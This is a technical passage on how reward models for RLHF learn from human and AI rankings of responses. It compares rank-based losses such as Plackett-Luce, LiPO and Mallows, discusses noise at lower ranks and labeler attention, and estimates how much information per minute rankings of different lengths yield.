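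The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes only two ways to learn from rankings, which are fitting the Plackett-Luce model and splitting the rankings into pairs. It also covers methods that record how strongly a labeler prefers one response, as a margin or a soft label. These methods can show that a labeler found two responses almost equal, but not that the labeler compared them carelessly.

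*ResponseRank* (2025) applies the Plackett-Luce model to rankings of *comparisons* rather than responses. It orders the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to produce score gaps in that order. An imaginary comparison with a gap of zero sits at the bottom of each list and pushes the real gaps above zero. Here too, the noise is the same at every rank.

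*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends rankings partly because, it says, a reward model can learn the absolute scale of rewards from them but only differences from pairs. This claim is wrong for the Plackett-Luce model the guide presents, which has the same arbitrary zero point and scale as the Bradley-Terry model. If labelers rank the lower positions less carefully, a full ranking can give a worse estimate of the scale than a single careful choice between two responses.

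Other methods treat the ranks unequally. LiPO (Tianqi Liu and colleagues, 2024) weights pairs by their positions. Many researchers keep only the best and worst responses. *STAIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow complex instructions, uses only the first choice. In *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), Tang and Feng try both the first choice and the top two.

| Method | What it learns from | Noise across ranks |
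|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | All implied pairs | Constant |
| Starling, DPO on rankings | The whole ranking | Constant |
| LiPO | All implied pairs, weighted by position | Constant |
| Highest against lowest | One pair per prompt | Ranks in between unused |
| *STAIF* | The first choice | Lower ranks unused |
| Tang and Feng | The first choice or the top two | Constant within a prompt |

### Weighting the top of the list

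LiPO borrows its weights from research on search engines, where a mistake in the first result matters more than one in the ninth. It splits a ranking into pairs and multiplies the loss for each pair by

$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \times \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where ψ is a response's quality label and τ is its place when the policy's current scores put the responses in order. If the differences in quality are equal, a pair in first and second place gets 5.3 times the weight of a pair in third and fourth place.

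LiPO's weighting can emphasize noisy lower ranks, even though it looks like a correction for them, because the places come from the policy's scores and not from the labeler's ranking. If the policy wrongly scores a terrible response highest, LiPO will give heavy weight to every comparison involving that response, including one that the labeler made hurriedly at the bottom of the list.

The weights also differ from a scale in that they represent how much a mistake matters to the developer, while a scale represents how much the developer should trust the label.

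### Keeping the ends or only the top

Tang and Feng say that academic researchers commonly use a reward model to score several responses to a prompt, then train on only the highest- and lowest-scored ones. If people did the ranking, training on only those two would avoid much of the noise. In the earlier example of four responses, with a scale that falls from 1 to 0.7 to 0.4, the first-ranked response is truly better than the last-ranked one 74% of the time. The third-ranked response is truly better than the fourth only 58% of the time, and the average over all six pairs is 64%.

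Training on only the best and worst responses exaggerates the differences in reward, and more so in longer lists, as the comparison of best-worst losses showed. It also gives the model no direct information about how good the middle responses are. There is less to gain from leaving out the middle when a reward model does the scoring. It scores each response separately, so there is no reason to expect more errors further down a list, though it can still misorder responses of similar quality.

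*STAIF* compares one preferred response with all the others and leaves the others unordered, using the same formula that Ziegler and colleagues used for their four-way choices. The stated reason is that the method considers only the top-ranked response. Because only stage 1 enters the loss, the method needs no assumption about noise at lower ranks.

### Training on the best response or the top two

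Tang and Feng are unusual in bringing choice models into language-model training deliberately. They point out that DPO comes from combining the Bradley-Terry model with rewards implied by the policy, and that a developer could replace Bradley-Terry with another choice model. They try the logit and a version of the Mallows model, which statisticians have used for rankings since 1957.

The Mallows model starts from a correct order and makes a ranking less likely the further it departs from that order. In the version that Tang and Feng use, each step down the correct order multiplies a response's chance of coming first by a number φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, four responses, from best to worst, come first 53%, 27%, 13% and 7% of the time. With two responses, the better one wins 67% of the time, whether it is slightly or much better. In a logit, its chance of winning depends on how much better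 it is.

A higher φ means noisier choices. Tang and Feng let φ vary between prompts and estimate it from the language model's uncertainty about each next word of the responses. Their method therefore gives less weight to some prompts, but it uses the same φ at every rank. This φ also reflects the model's uncertainty rather than a labeler's.

For the top two of five responses, the loss for one prompt is

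$$-\log\phi(x)\left[4\,\sigma\big(s(y_2)-s(y_1)\big)+\sum_{j=3}^{5}\sigma\big(s(y_j)-s(y_2)\big)\right]$$

where *s* is the score from DPO and the responses are numbered by rank. The order of the top two counts four times as much as the order of the second response and any one of those below it.

This model gives odd probabilities for second choices. Suppose the correct order is ABCD, φ is 0.5, and a labeler mistakenly puts B first. One would expect A to come next, but the model gives A only a 14% chance of second place, compared with 57% for C and 29% for D, because its distance measure counts putting A directly after B as three steps and putting C there as only one. The model may still be useful for training, but it's hard to defend as an account of how people rank.

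The Mallows loss may tolerate mistakes better for another reason. Tang and Feng train with a smoothed version of the loss, which lets a model learn from it in small steps. If the policy scores the dispreferred response of a pair 4 points higher, DPO pushes the scores toward the labelled order with a strength of 0.98, while the smoothed Mallows loss uses only 0.018 before multiplying by −log φ. A label that strongly contradicts the current policy therefore has almost no effect. This helps if the label was a mistake but hurts if the policy is wrong. It applies equally to careless first choices and careless last ones.

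To test these losses, Tang and Feng generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and ranked them with the Skywork reward model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these rankings, then measured how often an AI judge preferred its answers to those of older GPT-4 models on AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard (500 technical questions). The table gives the win rates in per cent, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge except in the last column.

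| Training data and loss | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, DPO | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Pairs, Mallows | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Single best, logit | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Single best, Mallows | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Top two, logit | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
| Top two, Mallows | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

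The top-two Mallows loss beat DPO by 13 points on the ordinary AlpacaEval score but by less than 1 point after adjusting for length, so many of the extra wins probably came from longer answers. Its lead on Arena-Hard disappeared when GPT-5-mini was the judge. Tang and Feng also trained Gemma-2-9B-it. On that model, the same loss beat DPO by 3.7 points on the ordinary AlpacaEval score but lost by 2.4 after the length adjustment, and it led by 1.6 on Arena-Hard with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

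Tang and Feng conclude that training on the top two generally works better than training on the single best. This holds for the Mallows loss on all four measures, but the logit does slightly worse with the top two on three of them. They didn't test whether adding a third rank would help, because they expected longer rankings to add noise as well as information.

The experiment also cannot show whether people's lower ranks are too noisy to use, because no people ranked the responses. It changes both the loss and the number of responses used, since some models were trained on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scored responses, while the others were trained on all five. A run that split each ranking of five into its ten pairs would have separated these two effects.

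### What do people's rankings of chatbots show?

The most direct evidence would be how often several labelers agree on each place in the list when they rank the same responses. No public dataset of ranked responses seems to include this. The nearest substitute is an experiment in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which asked 530 people in 52 countries to rank four chatbots.

The first of the four chatbots was an ordinary Llama model. Kirk and colleagues had fine-tuned the second on the pooled preferences of a diverse group that included these participants, and the third on the same preferences with an adjustment for each person. The fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt. Participants talked to all four side by side without knowing which was which, then ranked them. They did this for four topics, which gave about 2,100 rankings in total.

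Kirk and colleagues fitted a logit to the first choices and a rank-ordered logit to the full rankings. The table shows the odds of choosing each chatbot over the ordinary one. The last column is a rough estimate of the odds from the second and third choices alone, calculated from the other two columns and their margins of error.

| Chatbot | First choices | Full rankings | Second and third choices |
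|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on pooled preferences | 1.60 | 1.30 | 1.12 |
| Fine-tuned with a personal adjustment | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Personal description in the prompt | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Each fine-tuned chatbot's advantage shrinks by about 40% on the log-odds scale when the analysis includes the lower ranks. Each drop is about four times its standard error, calculated by the logic of a Hausman test, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At first sight, this looks like the attenuation that survey researchers have reported since 1987.

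But extra noise would move all the odds towards 1, including those of the chatbot with the personal description. If its disadvantage had shrunk by the same 40%, its odds from the full rankings would be about 0.87, but they are 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.83. The same pattern appeared when people ranked the chatbots by how personalised they felt.

In all three rows, the ordinary chatbot does better in the full rankings than in the first choices. Perhaps it was a middle option that few people loved or disliked. Such a chatbot would come first less often than its average appeal suggests, even if everyone ranked with perfect care. People may still have been somewhat careless with the lower ranks, but measuring how much would require fitting each stage separately and letting some chatbots vary in appeal more than others.

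Kirk and colleagues say that the two analyses lead to substantively identical conclusions, which is true for the order of the chatbots. The practical gap is also small, with the ordinary chatbot's estimated win rate about 20% from first choices and 22% from full rankings. However, these people ranked whole conversations, each of which took its own course. An InstructGPT labeler ranked fixed responses to one prompt, which may be easier to compare.

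Just after ranking the chatbots, the participants also rated each one from 0 to 100. When Kirk and colleagues turned the ratings into rankings, the favourite was the same 68.8% of the time, and about four-fifths of all pairs were in the same order, ignoring ties. That is a fair amount of inconsistency within a few minutes. Kirk and colleagues have released the data, so researchers could check whether people changed their minds more often about third place than about first.

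### AI rankers make different mistakes

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant and rank the same conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Across all participants, its rankings gave nearly the same average scores as the human ones, but they reversed the order of the two fine-tuned chatbots, whose scores were close.

GPT-4o's errors depended heavily on the order in which it read the conversations. It ranked the chatbot shown first as the best 33.8% of the time and the one shown last only 15.0% of the time. When GPT-4o also held the conversations, these rates were 44.9% and 7.2%. People showed only a mild preference for the chatbot shown last, ranking it best 28.6% of the time.

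A separate scale for each rank would do little about this, because the mistakes depend on where a response appears in the prompt, not on its rank. Shuffling the responses, as Kirk and colleagues recommend, at least stops the bias from always favouring the same one. The bias then acts as noise, which could affect the best responses as much as the worst. So a developer using AI-generated rankings, such as the GPT-4 rankings behind Starling, can't assume that the survey evidence about people's lower ranks applies.

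### What happens to the learned reward?

Noise that is the same at every rank does little harm, because a developer can offset it by weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

With the same falling scales as before, a reward model trained on rankings split into pairs would learn rewards of 1.08, 0.82, 0.48 and 0 for A, B, C and D, instead of 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The gaps shrink unevenly, but the order stays the same.

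More generally, labelers who get steadily more careless as they move down a ranking can't reverse the order of responses that always appear together. Suppose B is better than C, and take any ranking that has B above C. Swapping the two makes the ranking less likely, provided the scale never rises on the way down. B therefore wins more of its comparisons than C on average, and a reward model trained on all the pairs from that list gives B a higher score.

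The effect on the policy is modest in this example. If the starting model gives all four responses equal probability, the best policy under the penalty picks each one with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where *r* is the response's reward and β is the weight of the penalty.

| Rewards and penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards, β = 0.25 | 72.3% | 22.9% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
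| Learned rewards, β = 0.25 | 68.5% | 24.1% | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| Learned rewards, β = 0.22 | 72.4% | 22.1% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

Slightly weakening the penalty restores A's share and leaves only small errors in the other shares. However, D, the worst response, is still nearly twice as common as it should be, which would matter if it were dangerous rather than just dull.

The reward model can make more serious errors on new prompts. Suppose a warm tone adds 1 point and harmful advice subtracts 2. Labelers mostly compare tone among the good responses, where the scale is 1. They mostly compare harmful answers with useless ones at the bottom of the list, where the scale is 0.4. The reward model then learns the correct 1 point for a warm tone but a penalty of only 0.8 for harmful advice.

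A new prompt then produces two responses, one warm and harmful, the other curt and useless. The harmful response is 1 point worse by the true rewards, but the model scores it 0.2 points higher than the other. If the two responses were equally likely to begin with and β is 0.5, the policy chooses the harmful one 60% of the time, compared with 12% under the true rewards. Tuning the penalty can't fix this, because the policy will choose the harmful response at least half the time however strong the penalty is. The Stockholm bus survey showed the same kind of distortion.

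### When the hard comparisons are at the top

Noise can also vary for reasons other than carelessness at the bottom of a list. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that a labeler may pick each of two responses half the time because they are about equally good, or because the difference is large but takes effort to notice. A reward model trained only on the choices gives the two responses similar rewards in both cases.

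Xing's model, which is about pairs and not rankings, adds two terms to Bradley-Terry:

$$\log\frac{P(1 \succ 2)}{P(2 \succ 1)} = \eta + a\,(V_1 - V_2)$$

Here *a* is the attention a comparison receives, and η is a default leaning, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. Attention plays the same role as the scale μ, but it can vary from pair to pair, which can change the order of the learned rewards.

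Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0 points. In one version, labelers prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair gives A a reward of 0.52, B 0.63 and C 0. B's clear win over C raises its reward above that of A, whose advantages labelers rarely notice.

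Here comparisons involving the best response get the least attention, the opposite of what surveys have found. That may be realistic for RLHF. A survey card lists a bus's fare and punctuality, but a polished answer can contain a false claim that takes ten minutes to check, and the worst response may be obviously broken. In that case, a developer who assumed that the lower ranks were noisier would put more trust in the less reliable comparisons.

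The choices alone can't show which pattern is right. Xing proves that many combinations of rewards, attention and default leanings fit the same pairwise choices equally well, so more labels of the same kind don't help. Other measurements, such as response times, might help. In a perception experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, and the experimenters knew the true difference each time. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

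Response times alone would still be hard to interpret in RLHF, because a fast choice between two responses could mean either that the answer was obvious or that the labeler had stopped trying. The people in the experiment also differed by a factor of six in how strongly the true difference affected their choices, so developers may need to allow for differences between labelers as well as between ranks.

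### Why the problem may be small

A developer could reply that most preference data now come as pairs. A labeler who compares two responses makes only one choice, so there are no lower ranks. This is a strong answer to the problem of noisier lower ranks, but not to the problem of uneven attention. It also doesn't cover pairs extracted from a longer ranking, like those Ouyang and colleagues used.

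Scale also offers some protection against noisy lower ranks. Training on tens of thousands of prompts reduces the random error in the rewards, but it doesn't remove attenuation, because more rankings with the same noise lead to the same shrunken differences. A large network can learn more complicated patterns than a survey model with six coefficients. It could learn that harmful advice is very bad even in a warm answer, which would prevent the reversal in the example above. But it would need enough careful comparisons of such answers, and those are scarce if harmful answers nearly always rank at the bottom.

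Xing's analysis of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, also suggests that the errors are small on average. If a single score per chatbot explained the votes, the results would contain no cycles except by chance. Xing used 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots and found that cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). So a single score doesn't fully explain the votes, but after a rough correction for chance it loses only about 0.0013 bits per vote. The evidence for the excess is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and the excess could come from combining different voters and prompts rather than from lapses of attention.

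This evidence measures chatbots' average performance, which can hide large errors on a few kinds of response. The evidence also can't reveal every kind of uneven attention. If raters lean towards longer answers by default, and this gives a long answer the same bonus in every comparison, the votes will contain no cycles and the reward model will learn the bonus as though it were quality. Kirk and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters in a chatbot's opening reply raised its odds of being someone's favourite by 57%. Some of that may be a real preference for detail, but the fine-tuned chatbots had also learned to write longer replies.

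## How many responses should a labeler rank?

Collecting pairs avoids noisy lower ranks, but it uses labelers' time inefficiently because they have to read a prompt and two responses, which may be long, to make a single choice. A developer with a fixed labeling budget has to decide how many responses to show for each prompt, which ones, and how far down the list labelers should rank them.

### Choosing which responses to compare

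*D-optimal design* is a standard statistical method for planning such questions. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and length. The planned comparisons then determine an information matrix, which describes how precisely the developer can estimate the weights. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of this matrix, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

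If each comparison gives one unit of information about either accuracy or length, nine comparisons on length and one on accuracy give a determinant of 9 × 1 = 9, while five of each give 5 × 5 = 25. The criterion therefore favours sets of responses that differ in several ways.

Vermeulen and colleagues applied the criterion to simulated surveys in which 50 people ranked nine sets of four products. Their measure of error, roughly the average variance of the estimates, was 0.142 with randomly chosen products and 0.118 with the best design. When people using that design named only their favourite in each set, the error was 0.345. Ranking all four products instead of naming a favourite therefore reduced the error much more than improving the choice of products did, although the simulated people ranked every place equally carefully.

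The choice of set may matter more in RLHF, where there are more features and more candidates. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, extend D-optimal design to rankings of *K* items from a larger pool. If π(S) is the share of the budget spent on set *S*, and *x* is an item's list of features, their design solves

$$\max_\pi \; \log\det\Big(\sum_S \pi(S) \sum_{\{i,j\} \subset S} (x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^\top\Big)$$

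The formula contains no rewards, so a developer can plan all the rankings before collecting any. Planning them is difficult because there are so many possible sets. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 answers from 100.

Frank-Wolfe, a standard optimization method, starts with any plan, finds the set that would improve it fastest, shifts some of the budget to that set, and repeats. DopeWolfe, Thekumparampil and colleagues' version, searches only a random sample of sets at each step. On a problem with 161,700 possible sets of three, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes, and about 100 steps were usually enough.

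They tested DopeWolfe on two collections of search results and on Nectar, the dataset used to train Starling. With simulated rankings of two or three answers, it put more pairs in the right order than random selection or clustering did. A second test, on the search results only, used noise-free rankings from the datasets themselves. DopeWolfe again beat random selection, and both methods improved as *K* increased.

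These tests compare equal numbers of rankings without adjusting for the work involved, so they treat a ranking of ten as no more work than a ranking of two. The design also can't be used to choose *K*, because it only compares sets of the same size.

### A guarantee that improves with longer lists

Longer rankings contain more information, but the early mathematical guarantees for them got worse as *K* increased. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) proved a guarantee that improves as *K* increases. The table shows how the main term of each bound depends on *K*, the number of rankings *T*, the number of features *d*, and a limit *B* on the size of the weights. It leaves out constants and logarithms. The first and third bounds limit how much reward the final policy loses, and the second limits errors in predicted rewards.

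| Source | Main term of the bound | Change from K = 2 to K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | e^B K² √(d/T) | 20 times larger |
| Thekumparampil and colleagues | e^B K³ d/√T | 91 times larger |
| Lee and colleagues | d/√(KT) | 53% smaller |

Like Zhu and colleagues' bound, the one for DopeWolfe is probably just loose, since the algorithm's results improved with *K*.

Lee and colleagues' algorithm, M-AUPO, works online. A prompt arrives, the algorithm picks up to *K* responses from a pool, a labeler ranks them, and the algorithm updates its estimate before the next prompt. In the version that splits rankings into pairs, it looks for a set *S* with a high value of

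$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\{a,b\} \subset S} p_{ab}(1 - p_{ab})\, \lVert \phi_a - \phi_b \rVert^2_{H^{-1}}$$

Here φ is a response's list of features, and *p_ab* is the estimated chance that *a* beats *b*. The last factor measures how uncertain the reward difference between them is, given the information *H* gathered so far. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two responses look equally good and about 0.1 when one has an 88% chance of winning. The algorithm therefore tends to choose responses with different features but similar estimated rewards.

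M-AUPO starts with the pair that has the highest value. It then repeatedly adds the response that raises *f* the most, until the list is full or every addition would lower *f*. If all the estimated rewards were equal, adding a response could never lower *f*, so the algorithm would fill the list. It stops early when the remaining comparisons have predictable results or would reveal little. On Nectar, which has seven responses per prompt, it showed an average of 4.8 with the limit set to seven.

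The proof depends on *f* being divided by the number of responses, |S|. The policy loses reward when it confuses the best response with the one it picks, so the uncertainty about that pair has to shrink. The algorithm chooses the set with the highest *f*, so this set scores at least as high as the pair would on its own. Ranking the set removes |S| times as much uncertainty as *f*, but the total that all the rankings can remove grows only with the logarithm of *T*. Larger sets use up this total faster, so *f*, and with it the uncertainty about the pair, must fall sooner.

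Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee an error below roughly d/(K√T). From *K* = 2 to *K* = 9, this limit falls by a factor of 4.5, while their own bound falls by a factor of 2.1. In the earlier case with one feature and nearly equal rewards, the information rises from 0.5 to 6.17, so the error should fall by a factor of 3.5.

They tested the algorithm on 5,000 Nectar prompts and 5,000 from one of the search collections, with a reward model standing in for the labeler. Longer lists led to better policies on both datasets. With three responses per list, the policy's shortfall was 0.17 on Nectar and 0.22 on the search results, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 for randomly chosen lists.

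### Why split pairs did better

In a simulation with lists of five, M-AUPO's shortfall after 200 rankings was 0.02 when it split the rankings into pairs and 0.04 when it used the full-ranking loss. This looks odd because the rankings followed the rank-ordered logit, under which the full-ranking loss should extract about 8% more information.

Lee and colleagues attribute the result to an approximation. To choose a set under the full-ranking loss, the algorithm has to average over the rankings a labeler might give, and they estimated this average from only five random rankings. The pair version doesn't need this average and was also faster, taking 1.3 seconds instead of 6.9 for 200 rounds with lists of ten.

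Approximation may not fully explain the result, because split pairs still did slightly better, by 0.07 to 0.08, when the lists were chosen at random, which requires no averaging. Both versions also updated their estimates with quick approximate steps instead of refitting the model, and a list of five gives ten steps with pairs but only five with the full ranking. The experiment is good evidence for splitting rankings within this algorithm, but it doesn't contradict the calculation that whole rankings carry slightly more information.

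### When each choice is noisier than the last

All these guarantees assume the same noise at every rank. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) makes the same assumption in a setting where people name their top few priorities in order. The error shrinks with the total number of ranks collected, as though a person's fifth priority were as informative as their first.

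Suppose instead that the scale falls by 20% at each stage. By the eighth stage it is 0.21, close to the 0.19 to 0.24 that Bradley and Daly estimated for the Stockholm commuters. Information depends on the square of the scale, so each stage keeps 0.8² = 64% of the previous stage's reliability. For nine responses with nearly equal rewards, the total is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{9-j}{10-j} \times 0.64^{\,j-1} = 0.89 + 0.56 + 0.35 + 0.22 + 0.13 + 0.08 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 2.30$$

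With constant noise, the total information was 6.17 units, and the first three choices supplied 42% of it. Those choices now supply 78% of the new total. Even an endless list would provide only 1/(1 − 0.64) = 2.8 units, so longer lists are no longer guaranteed to keep reducing the error.

This change would not affect which responses DopeWolfe selects. When rewards are nearly equal, a falling scale reduces the information from every set of nine by the same factor, so the best sets stay the best. Only the comparison between lists of different lengths changes.

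The total of 2.30 also holds only if the loss weights each stage correctly. The next table shows how much information each loss uses, ignoring any overall shrinkage of the rewards.

| Loss, for a ranking of nine | Constant noise | Scale falls 20% per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-ordered logit with the correct scales | 6.17 | 2.30 |
| Rank-ordered logit that assumes constant noise | 6.17 | 1.89 |
| Split pairs | 5.40 | 2.27 |

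Splitting rankings into pairs loses almost nothing in this example. It gives the early stages more weight, and with nine responses the last stage gets 22% of the first stage's weight, close to the ideal 21%. The InstructGPT loss happens to weight the stages almost ideally for this rate of decline, but it still shrinks the reward differences to about 65% of their true size and can distort comparisons between good and bad responses.

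A developer who uses the rank-ordered logit with constant noise would do better to have labelers rank only the top five or six responses. Its information peaks there at 1.97, then falls to 1.89 as further ranking adds the noisiest choices to the loss.

### How long does a ranking take?

The time an extra choice adds depends on how much time labelers spend reading. In *How Many Questions Should You Ask in Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, Johnson and Orme (1996) reanalysed 21 commercial surveys, six of which asked for a second choice. The second choice took 14% as long as the first. That figure may be slightly low, because people who expect a second question may think about it while answering the first.

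The second choices were also less useful. An analyst had to multiply their coefficients by 1.36 to predict the first-choice ones, and the scaled coefficients were still too low for the most popular version of 30 out of 34 attributes. Johnson and Orme found no such bias in simulated data, so they attributed it to psychology and advised asking only for first choices. But if their simulated noise was Gumbel, they couldn't have detected the effect of a wrong noise distribution, which Yan and Yoo later described.

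Their advice makes sense for surveys, where a new question takes little time. By the end of the longer surveys, people needed only about 12 seconds per question, and their answers were no less reliable than at the start, even after 20 questions. But an RLHF labeler has to read a new prompt and new responses for each new question.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators needed 419 seconds on average, or about seven minutes, to compare two long responses to a difficult question about a source document. Marking the passages they liked and disliked and giving reasons added only 36 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues think this took little extra time because the comparison already required careful reading.

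Single words are at the other extreme, since they take almost no time to read. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed people as they judged how positive words were. Picking the most or least positive of *K* words and labeling it took about 4.01 + 0.63*K* seconds. Ranking all *K* words and marking where the positive ones ended took about 4.41*K* − 0.32 seconds. For four words, these formulas give 6.5 seconds for the first task and 17.3 seconds for the second.

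They then simulated annotators to see how many questions a classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy. The total labeling time is the number of questions multiplied by the time per question.

| Question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick and label one of four words | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and label them all | 191 | 55 minutes |

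Learning from rankings took by far the fewest questions but slightly more time than learning from picks, even though the simulated annotators ranked the last words as carefully as the first. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore built a version that chooses each question by how much information it should yield per second. It cut learning time by more than 57% compared with asking only for labels.

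### Five kinds of question

Nobody has timed people ranking nine chatbot responses, so comparing the options for RLHF requires some assumptions. Suppose a labeler spends 138 seconds reading the prompt and its source document, and 138 seconds reading each response. With two responses, reading takes 414 seconds in total, which leaves 5 of CH-Wang and colleagues' 419 seconds for the decision. We can estimate the time spent choosing from the formulas for words, which imply that each choice after the first takes about 4 seconds.

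The table compares a pair with four ways of judging nine responses. The last two columns give information per minute.

| Question | Minutes | Constant noise | Scale falls 20% per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 7.0 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Best of nine | 23.2 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Best and worst of nine | 23.2 | 0.183 | 0.062 |
| Top three of nine, in order | 23.3 | 0.112 | 0.077 |
| Full ranking of nine | 23.7 | 0.261 | 0.097 |

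Asking only for the best of nine long responses is the worst use of a labeler's time, because they read all nine but provide less than twice as much information as they would by comparing two. Ranking the other eight after that adds only about 2% to the time, so the lower ranks are worth collecting even when they are noisy.

Choosing between long responses probably takes more than 4 seconds, since a labeler may have to reread them. If more of CH-Wang and colleagues' 419 seconds went to choosing and less to reading, ranking all the responses would still beat ranking only the top three as long as each choice took less than about 75 seconds.

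The best-worst figures are the least certain. Vermeulen, Goos and Vandebroek (2010) found in *Obtaining more information from conjoint experiments by best-worst choices* that best-worst questions provide considerably more information than asking only for the best, and both columns show the same pattern. But the constant-noise figure depends on the assumption of Gumbel noise, which makes last place very informative. The falling-scale figure is based on treating the worst choice as a fresh decision, as noisy as any second choice. If labelers made a fresh decision but picked the worst response as carefully as the best, that figure would be 0.076, about the same as for the top three.

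### Is four better than nine?

A developer who can choose the list length should probably prefer a shorter list. The next table gives the information per minute from full rankings of different lengths. The last column assumes much shorter texts, with 10 seconds to read the prompt and 15 seconds for each response.

| Responses | Long, constant noise | Long, falling scale | Short, falling scale |
|---|---|---|---|
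| 2 | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.117 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.233 | 0.110 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.261 | 0.097 | 0.75 |

Longer lists are always better within this range if noise is constant. If the scale falls by 20% per stage, four or five responses are best for both long and short texts. The ninth response takes as long to read as the second but adds much less information.

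Sharing the prompt accounts for only part of the advantage over pairs. Even if reading the prompt and choosing took no time, a ranking of four would provide 38% more information per minute than a pair, because each response takes part in more than one comparison. When the items are single words and the scale falls this quickly, a pair provides more information per minute than any longer ranking, because there is little reading to save.

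A steeper decline in scale would remove most of the benefit of ranking more chatbot responses too. With the logit estimates of 0.48 and 0.18 for the scales of the Hong Kong bus operators' second and third choices, ranking four long responses would provide 0.078 units per minute, only 9% more than comparing a pair. The probit results suggest that the logit exaggerated that decline, so the real advantage may be larger.

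These calculations also leave out the variety of prompts. At the assumed speeds, a labeler covers about nine prompts an hour when comparing pairs, five when ranking four responses, and between two and three when ranking nine. A reward model has to work on prompts that weren't in its training data, so a developer might accept less information per minute in exchange for more variety.

The closest evidence comes from testing reward models instead of training them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) sorted the responses to each prompt using simulated noisy pairwise comparisons, with the total number of comparisons fixed. It checked how well a reward model's accuracy on the resulting test set predicted the quality of the policy. More responses per prompt helped when the policy generated several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, but with a small budget the benefit faded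 quickly. For policies trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, more responses made no clear difference. Because the budget counted comparisons instead of reading time, it also overstates the effort of ranking long lists.
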